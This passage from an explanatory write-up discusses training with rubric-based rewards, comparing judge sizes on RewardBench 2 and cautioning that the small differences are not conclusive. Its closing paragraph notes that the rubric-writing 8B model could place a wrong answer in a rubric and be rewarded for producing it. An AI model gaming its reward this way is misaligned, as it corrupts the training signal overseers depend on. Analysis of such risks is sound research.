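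But these rubrics all come from training with the 1.7B judge. To test the explanation, researchers would have to check whether training with a larger judge produces vaguer rubrics. The results also don't change steadily with judge size, since the 14B judge did nearly as well as the 1.7B one while the sizes between them did worse. When the researchers gave the finished rubrics to an 8B judge, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 39.7% to 62.4%, so a larger judge also benefits from precise criteria.

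The differences between the trained models are also small. The 1.7B judge's lead over the 14B one is 0.3 points, and the whole range is 2.8 points. Changing only the reward for rubrics, with the same 1.7B judge, moved the average between 66.9% and 69.5%, a range of 2.6 points. Without the coding tests, the 32B judge comes first. Each judge size has only one score, with no margin of error, and the other settings were kept from the main 1.7B run and may not suit the larger judges. The results suggest that judge size made little consistent difference here, but they don't show that a smaller judge is better.

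The stronger 8B model also helped the 1.7B judge by writing the reference answers into the rubrics. When a rubric gives the answer as 144, the judge only has to check whether the response matches it. If the 8B model produces a wrong answer, it may write that answer into the rubric and then earn a reward for giving it.
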